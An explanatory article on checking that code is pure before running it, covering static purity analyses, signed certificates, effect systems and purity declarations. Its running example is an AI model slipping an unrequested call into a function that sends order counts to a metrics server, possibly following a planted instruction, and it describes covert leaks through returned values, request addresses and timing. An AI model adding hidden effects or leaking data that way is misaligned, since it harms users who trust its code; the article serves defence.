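# Verifying that code is pure and free of side effects before running it

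## What pure code is, and how it is checked before it runs

A piece of code is pure, roughly, when it computes a result and does nothing else. A function that adds two numbers is pure. If it also writes the sum to a file, it has a side effect, which is anything code does to the outside world besides returning a result. Programmers like pure functions because they can reason about them like formulas, without asking when or how often they run. Purity is also useful for security. A pure function from an untrusted author may return a wrong answer, but it cannot delete a file or send a message. Anyone who can establish that the function is pure from its code alone knows this before running it.

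Suppose a retailer asks an AI model for a function that totals a list of orders, and the model submits this:

```
function total(orders):
    sum = 0
    for each order in orders:
        sum = sum + order.amount
    send(metrics_server, length(orders))
    return sum
```

The total is correct, but the fifth line also sends the number of orders to a metrics server, a machine that collects usage figures, though nobody asked for that. The model may have learned this from production code, which often reports such figures, or it may have followed an instruction that an attacker planted in a document it read. The retailer will not discover the extra line by testing the result, because the function always returns the right number. Watching the network during a test would catch this version, but it would miss one that sends the number only when the list holds more than a thousand orders, unless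 a test list is that long.

Here the model is the producer, which supplies the code, and the retailer is the consumer, which must decide whether to run it. The consumer can use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to learn what the function could do in any run. A static check would find the call to `send` even if the function made that call only under certain conditions.

A check is sound if it never accepts code that breaks the rule. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will cause a side effect. A sound check that always gives an answer must therefore make some false rejections, meaning that it rejects programs that would have caused no side effect. For example, if the model had written `if length(orders) < 0` in front of the call to `send`, the message could never go out, but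 a simple check would still reject the function.

Code is often checked in one place and run in another, perhaps months later and at a different company. A certificate is a record that accompanies the code and supports a claim about it, either as a proof that the consumer can check or as a signed statement. Just before execution, a component called the gate examines the code and its certificate, and rejects the code if either fails.

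These schemes often use bytecode, cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. Bytecode is a compact set of instructions executed by a program called a virtual machine instead of by a physical processor. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can verify.

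*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) combines these parts in one design. A compiler turns the producer's function into a module in WebAssembly, a bytecode format in which every module lists the outside functions it can call. A checker compares that list with an allowlist, a fixed list of the outside functions that a module may call. If every entry is on the allowlist, a certifier signs a certificate that contains the module's hash. The gate later recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and reads the module's list again. The retailer's function fails at the checker because `send` is not on the allowlist. If the model submits a clean version, gets a certificate for it and then swaps in the version with `send`, the hash no longer matches and the gate refuses the module. The guarantee depends on its trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly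 for it to hold. These include the WebAssembly runtime, the allowlist, the functions on it and the gate.

### Competing definitions

Checking that code is pure is of little use unless its producer and consumer mean the same thing by "pure". *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems* (Bao and Rompf, 2025) reports that there seems to be no universally agreed definition. Under the paper's own strict definition, pure code terminates, gives a deterministic result and has no effects. Effects include both outside actions, such as a network write, and internal changes that alter the result of another part of the program. Most working definitions are less strict, and they differ in what they leave out.

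Sălcianu and Rinard (2005), in *Purity and Side Effect Analysis for Java Programs*, consider only memory. They call a method (Java's word for a function that belongs to a class or object) pure if it changes no memory location that existed right before the call. A pure method may create new objects, alter them and return them. In their example, a method called `sumX` adds up the x coordinates of a list of points using an iterator, an object that keeps track of the position in the list. Each step alters the iterator, but `sumX` is pure because the iterator was created during the call. Another method, `flipAll`, is impure because it swaps the two coordinates of every point in the list, and those points existed before the call.

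*Allowing State Changes in Specifications* (Barnett, Naumann and colleagues, 2006) expresses the same idea as a formula and calls it weak purity. In the formula, h is the heap (the region of memory where a program keeps its objects) before an expression E runs, and k is the heap afterwards. E is weakly pure if, for every h and every k that can result from it, the part of k containing the objects that already existed in h is identical to h.

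The wording about memory can miss the side effect in the retailer's function, because sending a count over a network need not alter any object in the program. Barnett and colleagues fix this by representing input and output as objects too, each holding a sequence of items. Sending a message then lengthens a sequence that existed before the call, so the function is correctly classified as impure.

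A function that leaves memory unchanged can still return different results for the same input. In *Verifiable functional purity in java*, Finifter, Mettler and colleagues (2008) therefore define functional purity as determinism plus freedom from side effects, and show how to prove it for methods written in Joe-E, a subset of Java. Because a functionally pure method gives equal results for equal inputs, an auditor can repeat a computation and compare the results.

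The requirement also keeps data from earlier calls out of the function. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) describes an image viewer that accepts decoders from strangers. If a decoder cannot keep state between calls, it cannot leak anything about a confidential picture into the next one it decodes.

Returning a new object complicates determinism, because two calls return objects with equal contents at different places in memory, and a program can tell them apart. *Pure methods*, the tutorial for OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs against written specifications, therefore sets out four grades of purity. A `pure` method may return a new object, but a `spec_pure` method may not. A `strictly_pure` method creates no objects even internally, and a `no_state` method does not depend on the heap. A clean Java version of the order total returns a plain number but reads the order objects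 from the heap, so it can be `spec_pure` but not `no_state`. It can also be `strictly_pure` if its loop doesn't create an iterator.

Plenty of useful code fails these tests for harmless reasons. If the retailer's lists are long, a programmer might add a cache, a private table of totals already computed, so that a repeated request needs only a lookup. The function then fails the tests because a call may change a table that existed before it. Callers notice no difference except that repeated requests are faster. Barnett and colleagues call a function observationally pure if its side effects are invisible to its callers in this way. Such functions are common. Cok and Leavens (2008), in *Extensions of the theory of observational purity and a practical design*, give the example of Java's `equals` method, which specifications constantly need and which updates a hidden cache in some classes.

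To define "invisible" exactly, Barnett and colleagues look for a relation between heaps that is narrower than differing only in the contents of the cache. Two heaps that differ only there can still produce different answers if one holds a correct cached total for some list and the other a wrong one. The narrower relation might, for instance, hold only where every cached entry equals the value that the function would compute afresh. Related heaps must look the same to all code outside the class that owns the cache. Every method of that class, run on two related heaps, must return matching results and leave two related heaps. A function is observationally pure outside its class if some such relation exists and the function always leaves a heap that is related to the one it started from.

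Adding a single method can expose a side effect that was hidden from callers. Barnett and colleagues add a method called `leak` that returns the number of entries in the cache. A caller who compares that number before and after an operation that adds an entry can detect the side effect.

This definition covers only effects that the rest of the program can observe, which is a problem for anyone running untrusted code. Barnett and colleagues count a method as observationally pure even if it writes to a log file, as long as the program never reads that file. By that standard the metrics call is also pure, because the retailer's program never reads the metrics server. They chose this standard because they wanted programmers to be able to call functions inside assertions, the checks written into a program about its own state, without changing what the program computes, and a stray log line does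 no harm there. A retailer who cares where its order counts go needs a definition that also covers effects visible outside the program.

McCann defines a function as pure if its return value depends only on its arguments, it has no observable side effects outside the module's own memory, and it terminates for all valid inputs. It may overwrite anything within that memory. The termination requirement applies to the functions on the allowlist. McCann concedes elsewhere that a certified module can still loop forever, since a loop needs no outside function.

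An experimental extension of the compiler for the programming language Scala checks purity by tracking capabilities. A capability is a value or reference, such as a file handle or a network connection, that code needs to perform a given effect. The compiler records in each value's type which capabilities the value can reach, and a function is pure if it retains none. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* gives the example of a function that writes a log message and then adds one to its argument. Its type names the logger, so it cannot be used where the program requires a pure function. In *LACUNA* (2026), a function's type therefore serves as an allowlist of what its body may invoke.

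Retaining no capability is close to having no side effects, but they are not the same. Bao and Rompf show the difference with two small functions. One reads a mutable reference passed to it as an argument, so it has an effect when called even though it holds no capability of its own. The other returns a reference it has captured, which causes no effect but lets the caller cause one. Similarly, an order-total function that took a metrics connection as an argument would retain no capability but could still send data over that connection. The retailer therefore has to check what is passed to the function as well as what it retains.

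A function that retains no capability is not necessarily deterministic. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026) uses "pure" in both senses. It requires the predicates in its types to be deterministic and free of side effects, but elsewhere defines a pure function as one that captures nothing. The two senses coincide only if every source of variation, including the clock, is a capability.

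### Hard cases

The table applies the five definitions to cases where their results are likely to differ. Some entries follow from the wording of a definition, and others from rules in the system built on it.

| Case | No earlier object changed | Functionally pure | Observationally pure | No input or output outside the module | No capability retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cache of earlier results | Impure | Impure; Joe-E has no mutable global state to hold it | Pure if no caller can tell | Pure | Impure, unless a programmer vouches for it |
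| Log line | Unclear: no object need change | Impure | Pure if the program never reads the log | Pure if the allowlist has a logging function | Impure |
| Clock read | Pure | Impure | Depends on whether time counts as program state | Impure | Depends on whether the clock is a capability |
| Random number | Impure if it advances a stored seed | Impure | Impure if later draws change | Impure | Depends on whether the generator is a capability |
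| Exception | Pure | Pure if the exception object is immutable | Outside the model | Pure | Pure; the surrounding system catches it |
| Endless loop | Pure | Pure; Joe-E sets no limit on computation | Pure, for want of any outcome to judge | Pure for a module, impure for a function on the allowlist | Pure |
| Returned directive | Pure | Pure | Pure | Pure | Pure if the directive holds no capability |

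Definitions of purity are most evenly split on whether a cache is pure, and even a pure cache may be useless. In McCann's implementation, the host (the program that runs the module) creates a fresh instance for each call, so a cache in the module's memory starts out empty every time. Scala treats a mutable variable as a capability, which makes the cache impure by default. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, found this too strict for library code, and let a programmer mark a module as safe when its effects are unobservable. The compiler accepts the mark without checking it.

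Logging is the main concern. McCann traces one module through the whole process, and it imports four outside functions: two that read the input, one that sets the output, and `log`, which the checker classifies as pure. Whether `log` is actually pure depends on the host. If the host discards the logged text after the run, no data escapes through it. If the host writes the text to a disk and a monitoring service collects it, the module can leak the order count through `log` as well as it could through `send`. Odersky and colleagues, by contrast, remove the global print functions from the part of the standard library that untrusted code may use.

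Reading the clock changes nothing, so a definition of purity that forbids only changes allows it. Clock access still matters to a consumer because code that can read the date can behave well until a certain day and then misbehave. McCann's allowlist therefore omits the standard WebAssembly interface that provides clocks, random numbers, files and network sockets. OpenJML also forbids any method that a specification calls from reading the system clock. Generating random numbers is similar, except that many generators compute each number from a stored seed and then update the seed, which changes existing memory.

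Exceptions, which signal that code could not finish normally, are awkward because they give a function a second way to exit. Mettler and colleagues point out that an exception object travels up the chain of callers with everything it refers to, so it can carry a capability to code that should not have it. Joe-E keeps capabilities out of exception objects by requiring the objects to be immutable, and it does not let code catch the more serious exceptions that Java calls errors.

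Odersky and colleagues considered banning exceptions but judged it impractical, since dividing by zero or running out of memory can raise one anywhere. Their system turns a thrown exception into an ordinary failure value when the function returns. McCann treats the WebAssembly equivalent, a trap, as another deterministic outcome. OpenJML instead assumes that a method called in a specification throws no exceptions.

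Functional purity combined with McCann's boundary is the most useful of these standards for deciding whether to run a stranger's code. It rules out the metrics call and reading the clock, but allows a scratch table inside the module. It does not cover endless loops, which need a different remedy.

### Directives: effects in one place

A retailer's software has to charge cards and send invoices, which pure functions can't do themselves. The usual solution is for pure code to return descriptions of the effects it needs, called directives. A directive is a data structure that requests an effect without performing it, and a separate component, the interpreter, decides whether to carry it out. A pure version of the order total would drop the call to `send` and return both the sum and a list containing one directive, an HTTP request to the metrics server with the number of orders as its body.

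McCann builds the whole system around this pattern. The function in each workflow step takes its configuration and a read-only context, and returns either an error or a result with a list of directives. The directives are of fixed kinds, including language model calls, HTTP requests, file operations and calls to other workflows. After the function returns, the interpreter handles the directives one at a time. It verifies how far it can trust the source, checks permissions and confirms that the step is in the right phase. It performs the effect only after these checks, then validates the result and records what happened. McCann calls the line where the effect occurs the sole effect site.

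All the effects are still possible, but they now happen in the interpreter. If it approves the request, the metrics server receives the order count exactly as before. The difference for the retailer is that the request exists as plain data before anything happens. A rule such as "no requests to this server" can therefore be enforced in one component, where previously it depended on every function anyone had written. The drawback is that errors in that component, or an overly generous permission rule, now affect everything.

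The arrangement also constrains the programmer. The interpreter acts only after a function returns, so the function cannot request today's exchange rate and use it in the same call. It has to return the request, and a later step reads the rate from its context and does the arithmetic.

In McCann's implementation, a module constructs a directive by calling an outside function, which appends the directive to a list that the host keeps outside the module's memory. McCann argues that the construction is still pure because the list belongs to a single call, the module cannot read it back, and only the interpreter consumes it. That seems right, but the argument depends on how the host treats the list, which cannot be checked from the module's bytecode.

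The idea is much older than AI workflows. In Haskell, functions are pure by default. Bao and Rompf describe how the language uses structures called monads either to encode effects in pure code or to isolate them at the boundary with the runtime system, which performs them.

### What purity does not promise

A pure function can still return the wrong result. A function that totals orders but skips every refund is pure, and so is one that always returns zero. Mettler and colleagues state that the worst a malicious decoder can do in their image viewer is decode an image incorrectly. That may be acceptable for a picture on a screen, but the retailer also needs tests or a proof of correctness for a total that goes into a tax return. Odersky and colleagues list the correctness of results among the things their system does not address.

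A pure function can also fail to return. If the loop in the order total never moved on to the next order, the function would run forever without causing a side effect. Some definitions of purity, including Bao and Rompf's, rule this out, and OpenJML requires any method used in a specification to terminate. Most general-purpose languages don't enforce termination. Bao and Rompf note that even Haskell's pure functions may run forever or throw exceptions, and that proof assistants such as Coq, Agda and Lean enforce termination but give up general-purpose programming to do so. A consumer who cannot prove that a module terminates can still force it to stop. McCann suggests having the runtime stop the module after a set number of instructions.

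A pure function that is certain to finish may still need too much time or memory to be practical. Suppose the order-total function first lists every possible subset of the orders and then adds up the largest. With 40 orders there are about 1.1 trillion subsets. The function is pure and deterministic, and it would finish if given enough memory and time. Barnett and colleagues expressly exclude memory use and power consumption from what counts as an effect. Mettler and colleagues set no limit on computation either, reasoning that it is easy to restrict access to objects but not the use of processor time. The runtime has to set limits on memory and running time.

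The word "pure" misleads most easily about secrecy. If the order records contain card numbers, a pure function could return a total in which the digits after the third decimal place spell out one of them, and anyone who forwards the total also forwards the card number. Directives can hide more data. In McCann's example, a module puts a secret into the address of an HTTP request. The module is pure by every test above, and the leak occurs when the interpreter carries out the request. McCann leaves such cases to the interpreter's rules, which would have to detect the secret.

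Odersky and colleagues prevent leaks through the returned value by keeping sensitive data in a container that the untrusted code cannot open. The code can pass the container a function to apply to the contents, but the compiler accepts only a pure function, and the result stays inside the container. The function therefore cannot send the card number anywhere during the call, and the untrusted code cannot read it from the result.

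Pure code can still leak data through the time it takes to run. McCann writes that a certified module cannot leak data through side channels, meaning indirect signals such as running time, because it has no means of input or output. The claim is too strong. Odersky and colleagues, whose pure functions also have no means of input or output, acknowledge that code could reveal one bit of a secret by running for a longer or shorter time depending on its value. For example, a function that totals orders could run a long, pointless loop whenever a particular customer appears in the list. It would send nothing and return the right sum, but anyone who could time the call would learn whether that customer had placed an order.

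## Inferring purity from existing code

Most code doesn't declare its side effects. The header of a Java method lists the types of its arguments and result, and it looks the same whether the method only adds numbers or also sends them somewhere. To determine what the method could do, an analyser has to examine its body and the bodies of all the methods it calls.

The simplest rule is to accept a method as pure only if it does no input or output, writes to no object and calls only methods that pass the same test. Sălcianu and Rinard describe earlier Java checkers that worked this way. Such a checker rejects `sumX`, their example method that adds up coordinates, because stepping through a list alters an iterator. To accept `sumX`, an analyser must distinguish objects the method creates from objects that existed before the call.

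### Following objects through a method

Sălcianu and Rinard's analysis does this by building a points-to graph, a map of the part of memory that a method touches. Each node stands for one or more objects, and each arrow stands for a field through which one object refers to another. Suppose the retailer has a Java method that makes a receipt for the first order in a list:

```
static Receipt receiptFor(OrderList list) {
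    Receipt r = new Receipt();
    Order o = list.head;
    r.order = o;
    r.total = o.amount;
    return r;
}
```

Objects that the method creates get inside nodes, one for each `new` expression in the code. Objects from elsewhere get outside nodes, which are either parameter nodes, for objects passed in as arguments, or load nodes, for objects that the method reads from existing ones. The graph starts with only a parameter node P, which stands for the list. The analyser then goes through the body, adding to the graph and keeping a separate set, W, of the fields that the method changes.

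| Line | Addition to the graph | Addition to W |
|---|---|---|
| `Receipt r = new Receipt();` | Inside node I for the receipt | None |
| `Order o = list.head;` | Load node L for the order, and an arrow `head` from P to L | None |
| `r.order = o;` | An arrow `order` from I to L | None, because I is new |
| `r.total = o.amount;` | None, because amounts are numbers and not objects | None, because I is new |
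| `return r;` | None | None |

The analyser also tracks which objects escape, meaning that code outside the method can reach them. The list and the order inside it escape from the start because the caller holds the list. The receipt does not escape until the method returns it. An object escapes globally if the method stores it in a static field, which any part of the program can read, or passes it to a native method, which is written in another language that the analyser cannot inspect. The analyser assumes that unknown code may change such an object at any time.

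Let A be the set of nodes reachable from the parameter nodes through references that the method read. The method is pure if no node in A escapes globally and W contains no field of any node in A. For `receiptFor`, A contains P and L, and W is empty, so the method is pure even though it creates an object and writes to two of that object's fields.

If the fourth line is replaced with `r.order.paid = true`, the method becomes impure. The new line mentions only `r`, the fresh receipt, but the arrow `order` leads from the receipt to L, an order that existed before the call, so the analyser adds the field `paid` of L to W. The analysis can also tell a reviewer which data the method may change, in this case `list.head.paid`.

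Calls need one more step. Suppose the method used a setter, `r.setOrder(o)`, in place of its third line. The analyser examines the setter before its callers and finds that it changes the object it is called on. At the call inside `receiptFor`, the analyser matches that object with I. The analyser then drops the change because it affects only a new object. When subclasses override a method, a call could reach several versions, so the analyser merges the results for all of them. Recursive methods may need several passes, but the passes eventually end because the number of nodes is bounded.

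The rule covers only memory, so it would accept a call to a native method that takes a plain number and transmits it. Anyone who uses the analysis to screen a stranger's code should therefore treat every native method as impure unless a trusted person has listed it as harmless. Infer's experimental *Purity* checker for C, C++, Objective-C and Java similarly treats any function it has no description of as changing global state.

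Sălcianu and Rinard tested their analysis on Java Olden, a set of ten small programs that includes a minimum spanning tree and a simulated health-care system. Each run covered between 203 and 308 methods, including library code, and took 3.4 to 7.2 seconds on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4. The share of a program's own methods that the analysis found pure ranged from 31% in Power to 89% in Perimeter.

### Inferring purity through types

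JPPA, the tool that implements this analysis, needs a complete program with an entry point, so it cannot analyse a library by itself. *ReIm & ReImInfer* (Huang, Milanova and colleagues, 2012) treats purity as a typing problem, which makes it possible to analyse any set of classes. ReIm is a set of typing rules, and ReImInfer is a program that works out the types without help from the programmer.

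ReIm gives every reference one of three labels. A method can change an object through a `mutable` reference, but it can't use a `readonly` reference to change the object or anything reachable from it. A `polyread` reference behaves like a `readonly` one inside the method, but the method may return the object to a caller that then changes it.

ReImInfer starts with a set of possible labels for each reference and removes those that break a rule. The statement `o.paid = true` leaves only `mutable` for `o`. If `o` came from `list.head`, a later pass leaves only `mutable` for `list` as well. ReImInfer repeats these passes until nothing changes, then picks the most restrictive remaining label for each reference. A method is pure if none of its parameters, including the object it is called on, is labeled `mutable`, and a similar label covering static fields isn't `mutable` either. Each reference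 has at most three labels to remove, so in the worst case the work grows with the square of the program's size. In the tests, it grew roughly in proportion to size.

ReIm's labels take less computation than a graph because ReIm treats a whole structure as a unit, but this can make it classify pure code as impure. In `receiptFor`, `r` must be `mutable` because the method sets the receipt's fields. Suppose another method marks a receipt's order as paid. The rules then make the field `order` `polyread`, and they require anything stored in that field of a `mutable` receipt to be `mutable` too. This makes `o` `mutable`, and through it `list`, so ReImInfer now calls `receiptFor` impure although nobody has edited it. Sălcianu and Rinard's graph has separate nodes for the receipt and the order, so their analysis still finds `receiptFor` pure.

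Huang and colleagues ran ReImInfer on 13 programs and libraries with 766,000 lines in total. It classified between 31% and 69% of the methods in each as pure. Analyzing the smallest program took 3.2 seconds, and analyzing the largest, with 348,000 lines, took 81.1 seconds.

Huang and colleagues also compared ReImInfer with JPPA on the Olden programs, where ReImInfer accepted 175 of 326 methods as pure and JPPA accepted 125. They investigated why the tools disagreed about 59 methods. JPPA had rejected 38 constructors and three other methods that its own definition of purity allows. It had also accepted a method that changes an existing object, apparently because of a bug. ReImInfer had accepted four methods that advance an existing iterator, because it treats certain private fields as local variables. For someone deciding whether to run a stranger's code, the five wrong acceptances matter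 more than the 41 wrong rejections.

### Grading impurity

JPPA and ReImInfer give only a yes-or-no answer about whether a method has side effects, so both would accept a method whose result depends on the time of day. *A unified lattice model and framework for purity analyses* (2018) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a scale that also covers determinism. Helm's *Modular Collaborative Program Analysis* (2023) describes the full scale and OPIUM, a tool that places Java methods on it.

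The scale has 13 levels. Twelve of them are combinations of three properties. A method may or may not be deterministic. It may change no existing object, only the object it is called on, or any of its arguments. It may or may not need an exemption for effects that the user has chosen to ignore, such as logging. The thirteenth level is for impure methods.

OPIUM first grades each method as pure, the strictest level, and lowers the grade whenever a statement requires it. If the method reads a field that could change between calls, it no longer counts as deterministic. If it writes to a static field, it becomes impure. If it raises an exception, it needs an exemption, because Java exceptions carry a record of the calls in progress, which can differ between two calls with the same arguments. Calling a method with a lower grade can lower the caller's grade to match.

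The default settings exempt logging and console output. This suits a programmer trying to understand a large business application, but a retailer worried about leaked order counts would have to turn the exemption off.

Helm ran OPIUM on XCorpus, a collection of Java programs, leaving out one program with invalid bytecode. Of 469,727 methods, 15.7% were pure on the strict definition, 9.6% were free of side effects but not deterministic, and 62.2% were impure. The rest were at other levels between strictly pure and impure. Just under 62% of methods were impure in both Java's own library and Scala's.

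Determinism is a much harder test to pass than freedom from side effects. In the Olden programs, OPIUM found 189 methods without side effects, including those that needed an exemption, but only 88 of these were also deterministic. An auditor who wants to rerun a computation and compare results could therefore rely on fewer than half of the methods that are pure by Sălcianu and Rinard's definition. Helm checked OPIUM's results on these programs by hand and found no methods that it had wrongly accepted.

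| Analysis | Code analysed | Share found pure | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sălcianu and Rinard | Ten Olden programs | 31–89% of the programs' own methods | 3.4–7.2 s |
| Huang and colleagues | 13 programs and libraries | 31–69% | 3.2–81.1 s |
| Helm | Batik and Xalan, two large Java projects | 41–43% without side effects; 23–25% also deterministic | 103–104 s |

The rows can't be used to rank the tools, because the machines, programs and counting rules all differ. Reported results vary even for one tool on one program. Sălcianu and Rinard report that JPPA found 47% of methods pure in BH, an Olden program that simulates moving bodies. Huang and colleagues got 29% from the same tool, and Helm's figures work out to 41%. Part of the gap comes from which methods each study included, and part probably from how the tool treated constructors.

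Helm compared the tools OPIUM and ReImInfer on Batik and Xalan. OPIUM found 42.6% of Batik's methods free of side effects and ReImInfer found 37.9%, in the same amount of time. On Xalan, OPIUM found 40.8% in 104 seconds, and ReImInfer found 38.0% in 140 seconds.

The field has moved slowly since. The Java tools that Bao and Rompf listed in October 2025 all date from 2012 or earlier. The page for OPAL's *OPIUM* describes refinements made after the 2018 paper, including a stricter purity level for methods that do not read global values that are fixed during a run but may differ between runs. That level would suit an auditor who reruns code on another machine. Infer's developers have deprecated their purity checker and plan to remove it.

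### What Rice's theorem rules out

Because of Rice's theorem, no amount of engineering can rid a sound analyser of false rejections altogether. The argument, as McCann gives it, has three premises:

1. Whether a program will cause a side effect is a question about what it does when it runs, and not about how its text looks.
2. Some programs cause side effects and others do not.
3. Rice's theorem says that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. This holds for any language that can express every computation, as all general-purpose languages can.

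No algorithm can correctly sort every program into pure and impure. For any program `p` without side effects, a second program can run `p` and then send a message. The second program sends its message exactly when `p` finishes, so a perfect purity checker could also determine whether `p` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

That still leaves room for a sound checker that sometimes rejects pure code. Such a checker over-approximates, accounting for everything the program could do and some things it could not. Sălcianu and Rinard's analysis does this when it merges the graphs from both branches of an `if`, or when it allows for every method that a call might reach. As long as the extra possibilities only add side effects, the checker never accepts impure code. McCann accepts that such a check is possible in theory.

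Rice's theorem does not determine how much harmless code such a checker will reject. A sound checker could reject every program or only one harmless program in a million. For a retailer, the rate of false rejection decides whether the check is usable, but it cannot be calculated from the published shares of code judged impure. OPIUM classifies 62% of methods as impure, for example, and most of them may really be impure.

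To measure how often a tool wrongly rejects pure methods, someone has to establish independently which methods are pure. Huang and colleagues did this on a small scale, comparing ReImInfer's results with JPPA's on 163 methods from four randomly chosen classes in ejc, the Eclipse Java compiler. ReImInfer had wrongly rejected six, or about 4%. In each case the method itself was pure, but a subclass replaced it with an impure version, and ReImInfer requires both to pass.

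The Batik comparison suggests that ReImInfer wrongly rejects pure methods at a higher rate. OPIUM accepted 6,780 of Batik's methods and ReImInfer accepted 6,072. If none of the methods OPIUM accepted has side effects, ReImInfer rejected at least a tenth of Batik's pure methods. The true figure may be lower, because OPIUM exempts logging and exceptions, which could account for some of the difference.

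Both estimates come from code that was not written to pass a purity check. A producer who knows the rules can often rewrite a rejected function so that it passes, and an AI model can do so in seconds. A false rejection may therefore require only another attempt when the code is newly commissioned, but it could mean months of work for a large existing library.

### Hidden effects in dynamic languages

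All these analyses depend on knowing which code a call will run. In Java, the types of the objects usually narrow this to a few candidates. Many dynamic languages let a program choose or even create the code at run time, which leaves a static checker little to examine. McCann describes five features of this kind on the BEAM, the virtual machine that runs Erlang and Elixir.

| Feature | What it allows | What a static checker cannot see |
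|---|---|---|
| Dynamic dispatch | The program picks the function to call from values it computes as it runs | Which function will run |
| Code evaluation | The program treats a piece of text as code and runs it | What the text will contain |
| Native functions | The program calls machine code from a library loaded into the virtual machine | What the machine code does |
| Ports | The program starts a separate operating-system program and exchanges messages with it | What the other program does |
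| Module loading | The program adds new bytecode to the running system | What the new bytecode contains |

A function can use one of these features to cause any side effect without importing an input/output module, so a checker that looks only at imports will miss the side effect. McCann notes that a checker can search for direct uses of the features, but that a determined author can disguise them. A sound checker has to reject any code that might use one of these features, whatever the code's purpose.

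For most of the five, that seems a small loss. A function that totals orders has no reason to start another program or load bytecode. But ordinary Erlang code uses dynamic dispatch all the time. For example, a shop might keep the name of its payment module in a configuration file so that it can change payment companies without editing the program. In *Must and May convention*, a 2017 thread on the Erlang mailing list, one contributor describes dynamic calls as "pretty important" and says they make it impossible for Dialyzer, Erlang's static analyser, to infer purity. If a widely used helper function contains one dynamic call, a sound checker must also reject every function that calls the helper, directly or indirectly.

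McCann concludes that a sound check on the BEAM would reject most legitimate workflow functions written in ordinary Elixir. This is plausible, but McCann argues from the features of the language and doesn't count rejected functions. The share rejected would also depend on who writes the code. A retailer that commissions short calculations could forbid dynamic calls from the outset and lose little. McCann also warns of an endless contest between people who hide effects and people who search for them. That is a strong objection to checkers that look for known patterns, but not to checkers that reject whatever they cannot resolve.

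Java has a milder form of the problem called reflection, which lets a program look up classes and methods by name as it runs. Helm cites a study that found reflection in 96% of the Java projects it examined. Helm also tested the call-finding algorithms of WALA and Soot, two widely used frameworks for analysing Java. The algorithms handled between 41% and 62% of 123 test cases soundly, and none passed any test of dynamic class loading. OPIUM may also miss a field that a program changes through reflection. So the Java tools reject less good code than a sound BEAM checker would, partly because they accept some risk of being wrong. That risk is reasonable for a programmer looking for bugs, but not for a retailer whose code comes from someone with a motive to exploit what the tools miss.

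### Taking the programmer's word

Some systems skip the analysis and let programmers declare that a function is pure. In GCC, a compiler for C and C++, a programmer who adds the `pure` attribute to a function promises that it does nothing except return a value, though the value may depend on data in memory. GCC uses this promise to remove repeated calls but does not verify it.

If the promise is false, the side effect becomes unpredictable. Suppose a C version of the order total function still sends a message to the metrics server, and someone labels it `pure`. A program that calls it twice on the same list may send two messages, one, or none if nothing uses the result. The number can change with the optimisation setting.

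In the database system PostgreSQL, developers can label a function `IMMUTABLE` to promise that it does not modify the database and always returns the same result for the same arguments. PostgreSQL relies on this promise when it uses the function to build an index, a stored table of results that speeds up searches. Suppose a retailer labels a function `IMMUTABLE` although it looks up the current tax rate, and then indexes orders by their price with tax. When the rate changes, the index still holds the old prices. A search that uses the index and a search that reads every order will then return different results, and neither will report an error.

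PostgreSQL enforces part of the promise. If the function is written in SQL or one of the standard procedural languages, it cannot contain a command that modifies data. It can still call another function that does, and PostgreSQL does not check that the calling function's results stay the same.

A false purity declaration can also undermine a proof. ESC/Java, a tool that tries to prove that Java programs meet their written specifications, relies on purity declarations without checking them. Sălcianu and Rinard call this a major source of the tool's unsoundness.

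Sălcianu and Rinard's own analysis also needed declarations. In a second experiment, they examined methods that check whether a data structure is consistent, for eight structures including three from Java's standard library. These methods call `equals`, `hashCode`, `compareTo` and `toString` on the objects in the structure. The analyser could not determine what those objects would be, so they had it treat all four methods as pure. It then classified every consistency check as pure, in three to nine seconds per structure.

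The tool also tested the assumption on the versions of those methods it encountered, and some failed. Sălcianu and Rinard inspected the failures by hand, found that the methods changed only caches, and accepted them, acknowledging that this made the analysis unsound. ReImInfer makes the same four exceptions, and OPIUM makes three of them, leaving out `toString`.

It is sensible to trust `hashCode` in Java's standard library classes, but any Java class can define its own. A tool that treats every `hashCode` as pure will accept one that sends the order count to a metrics server. A retailer who uses these tools on submitted code should keep the exceptions for library classes and remove them for all classes the producer wrote.

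## Languages whose types show purity

Inferring purity from finished code is difficult when the analyser can't tell which function a call will run. A language designer can avoid the problem by making each function's type show what effects the function may have. The type stays with the function wherever the program passes or stores it, so the compiler can check a call without finding the function's body. The compiler checks each body against its type once and rejects the program if the body has an effect that the type doesn't allow.

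### Effect systems

John Lucassen and David Gifford developed this idea at MIT in the 1980s. They wanted compilers to know which parts of a program could run at the same time, or run once and have their results reused, rather than to contain untrusted code. Lucassen (1987) explains in *Types and Effects* that earlier methods needed a complete map of which functions call which. That map can't be determined exactly in advance if functions can be passed as arguments, returned as results or stored in data structures. In an effect system, the programmer states the effects at certain points, and the compiler infers the rest and verifies what the programmer stated.

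Every expression in such a language has a type, which describes its value, and an effect, which describes what else may happen while the program computes that value. A function also has a latent effect, which occurs only when the program calls it. For example, defining a function that sends a message has no effect, because the function sends the message only when called.

The central rule covers function calls. In the notation below, adapted from Wadler and Thiemann's *The Marriage of Effects and Monads*, `e : A ! s` means that expression `e` gives a value of type `A` and has at most the effects in the set `s`. The arrow `-[s]->` marks a function with latent effect `s`.

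```
f : (A -[s]-> B) ! s1        x : A ! s2
---------------------------------------
       f(x) : B ! s1 ∪ s2 ∪ s
```

If evaluating `f` may have effects `s1` and evaluating the argument `x` may have effects `s2`, then the call `f(x)` may have effects `s1` and `s2`, as well as the function's latent effect `s`.

Suppose the retailer's language gives `send` the latent effect {network}. In the call `send(metrics_server, length(orders))`, looking up `send` and computing the arguments have no effects, so the effect of the call is {network}. The call is in the body of `total`, so the latent effect of `total` includes {network}. If the retailer requires a function with an empty latent effect, the compiler rejects `total`.

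The compiler would also reject it if the call were guarded by `if length(orders) < 0`, which is never true. Lucassen's rule for conditionals combines the effects of both branches as if both always ran, which Lucassen admits is rather conservative.

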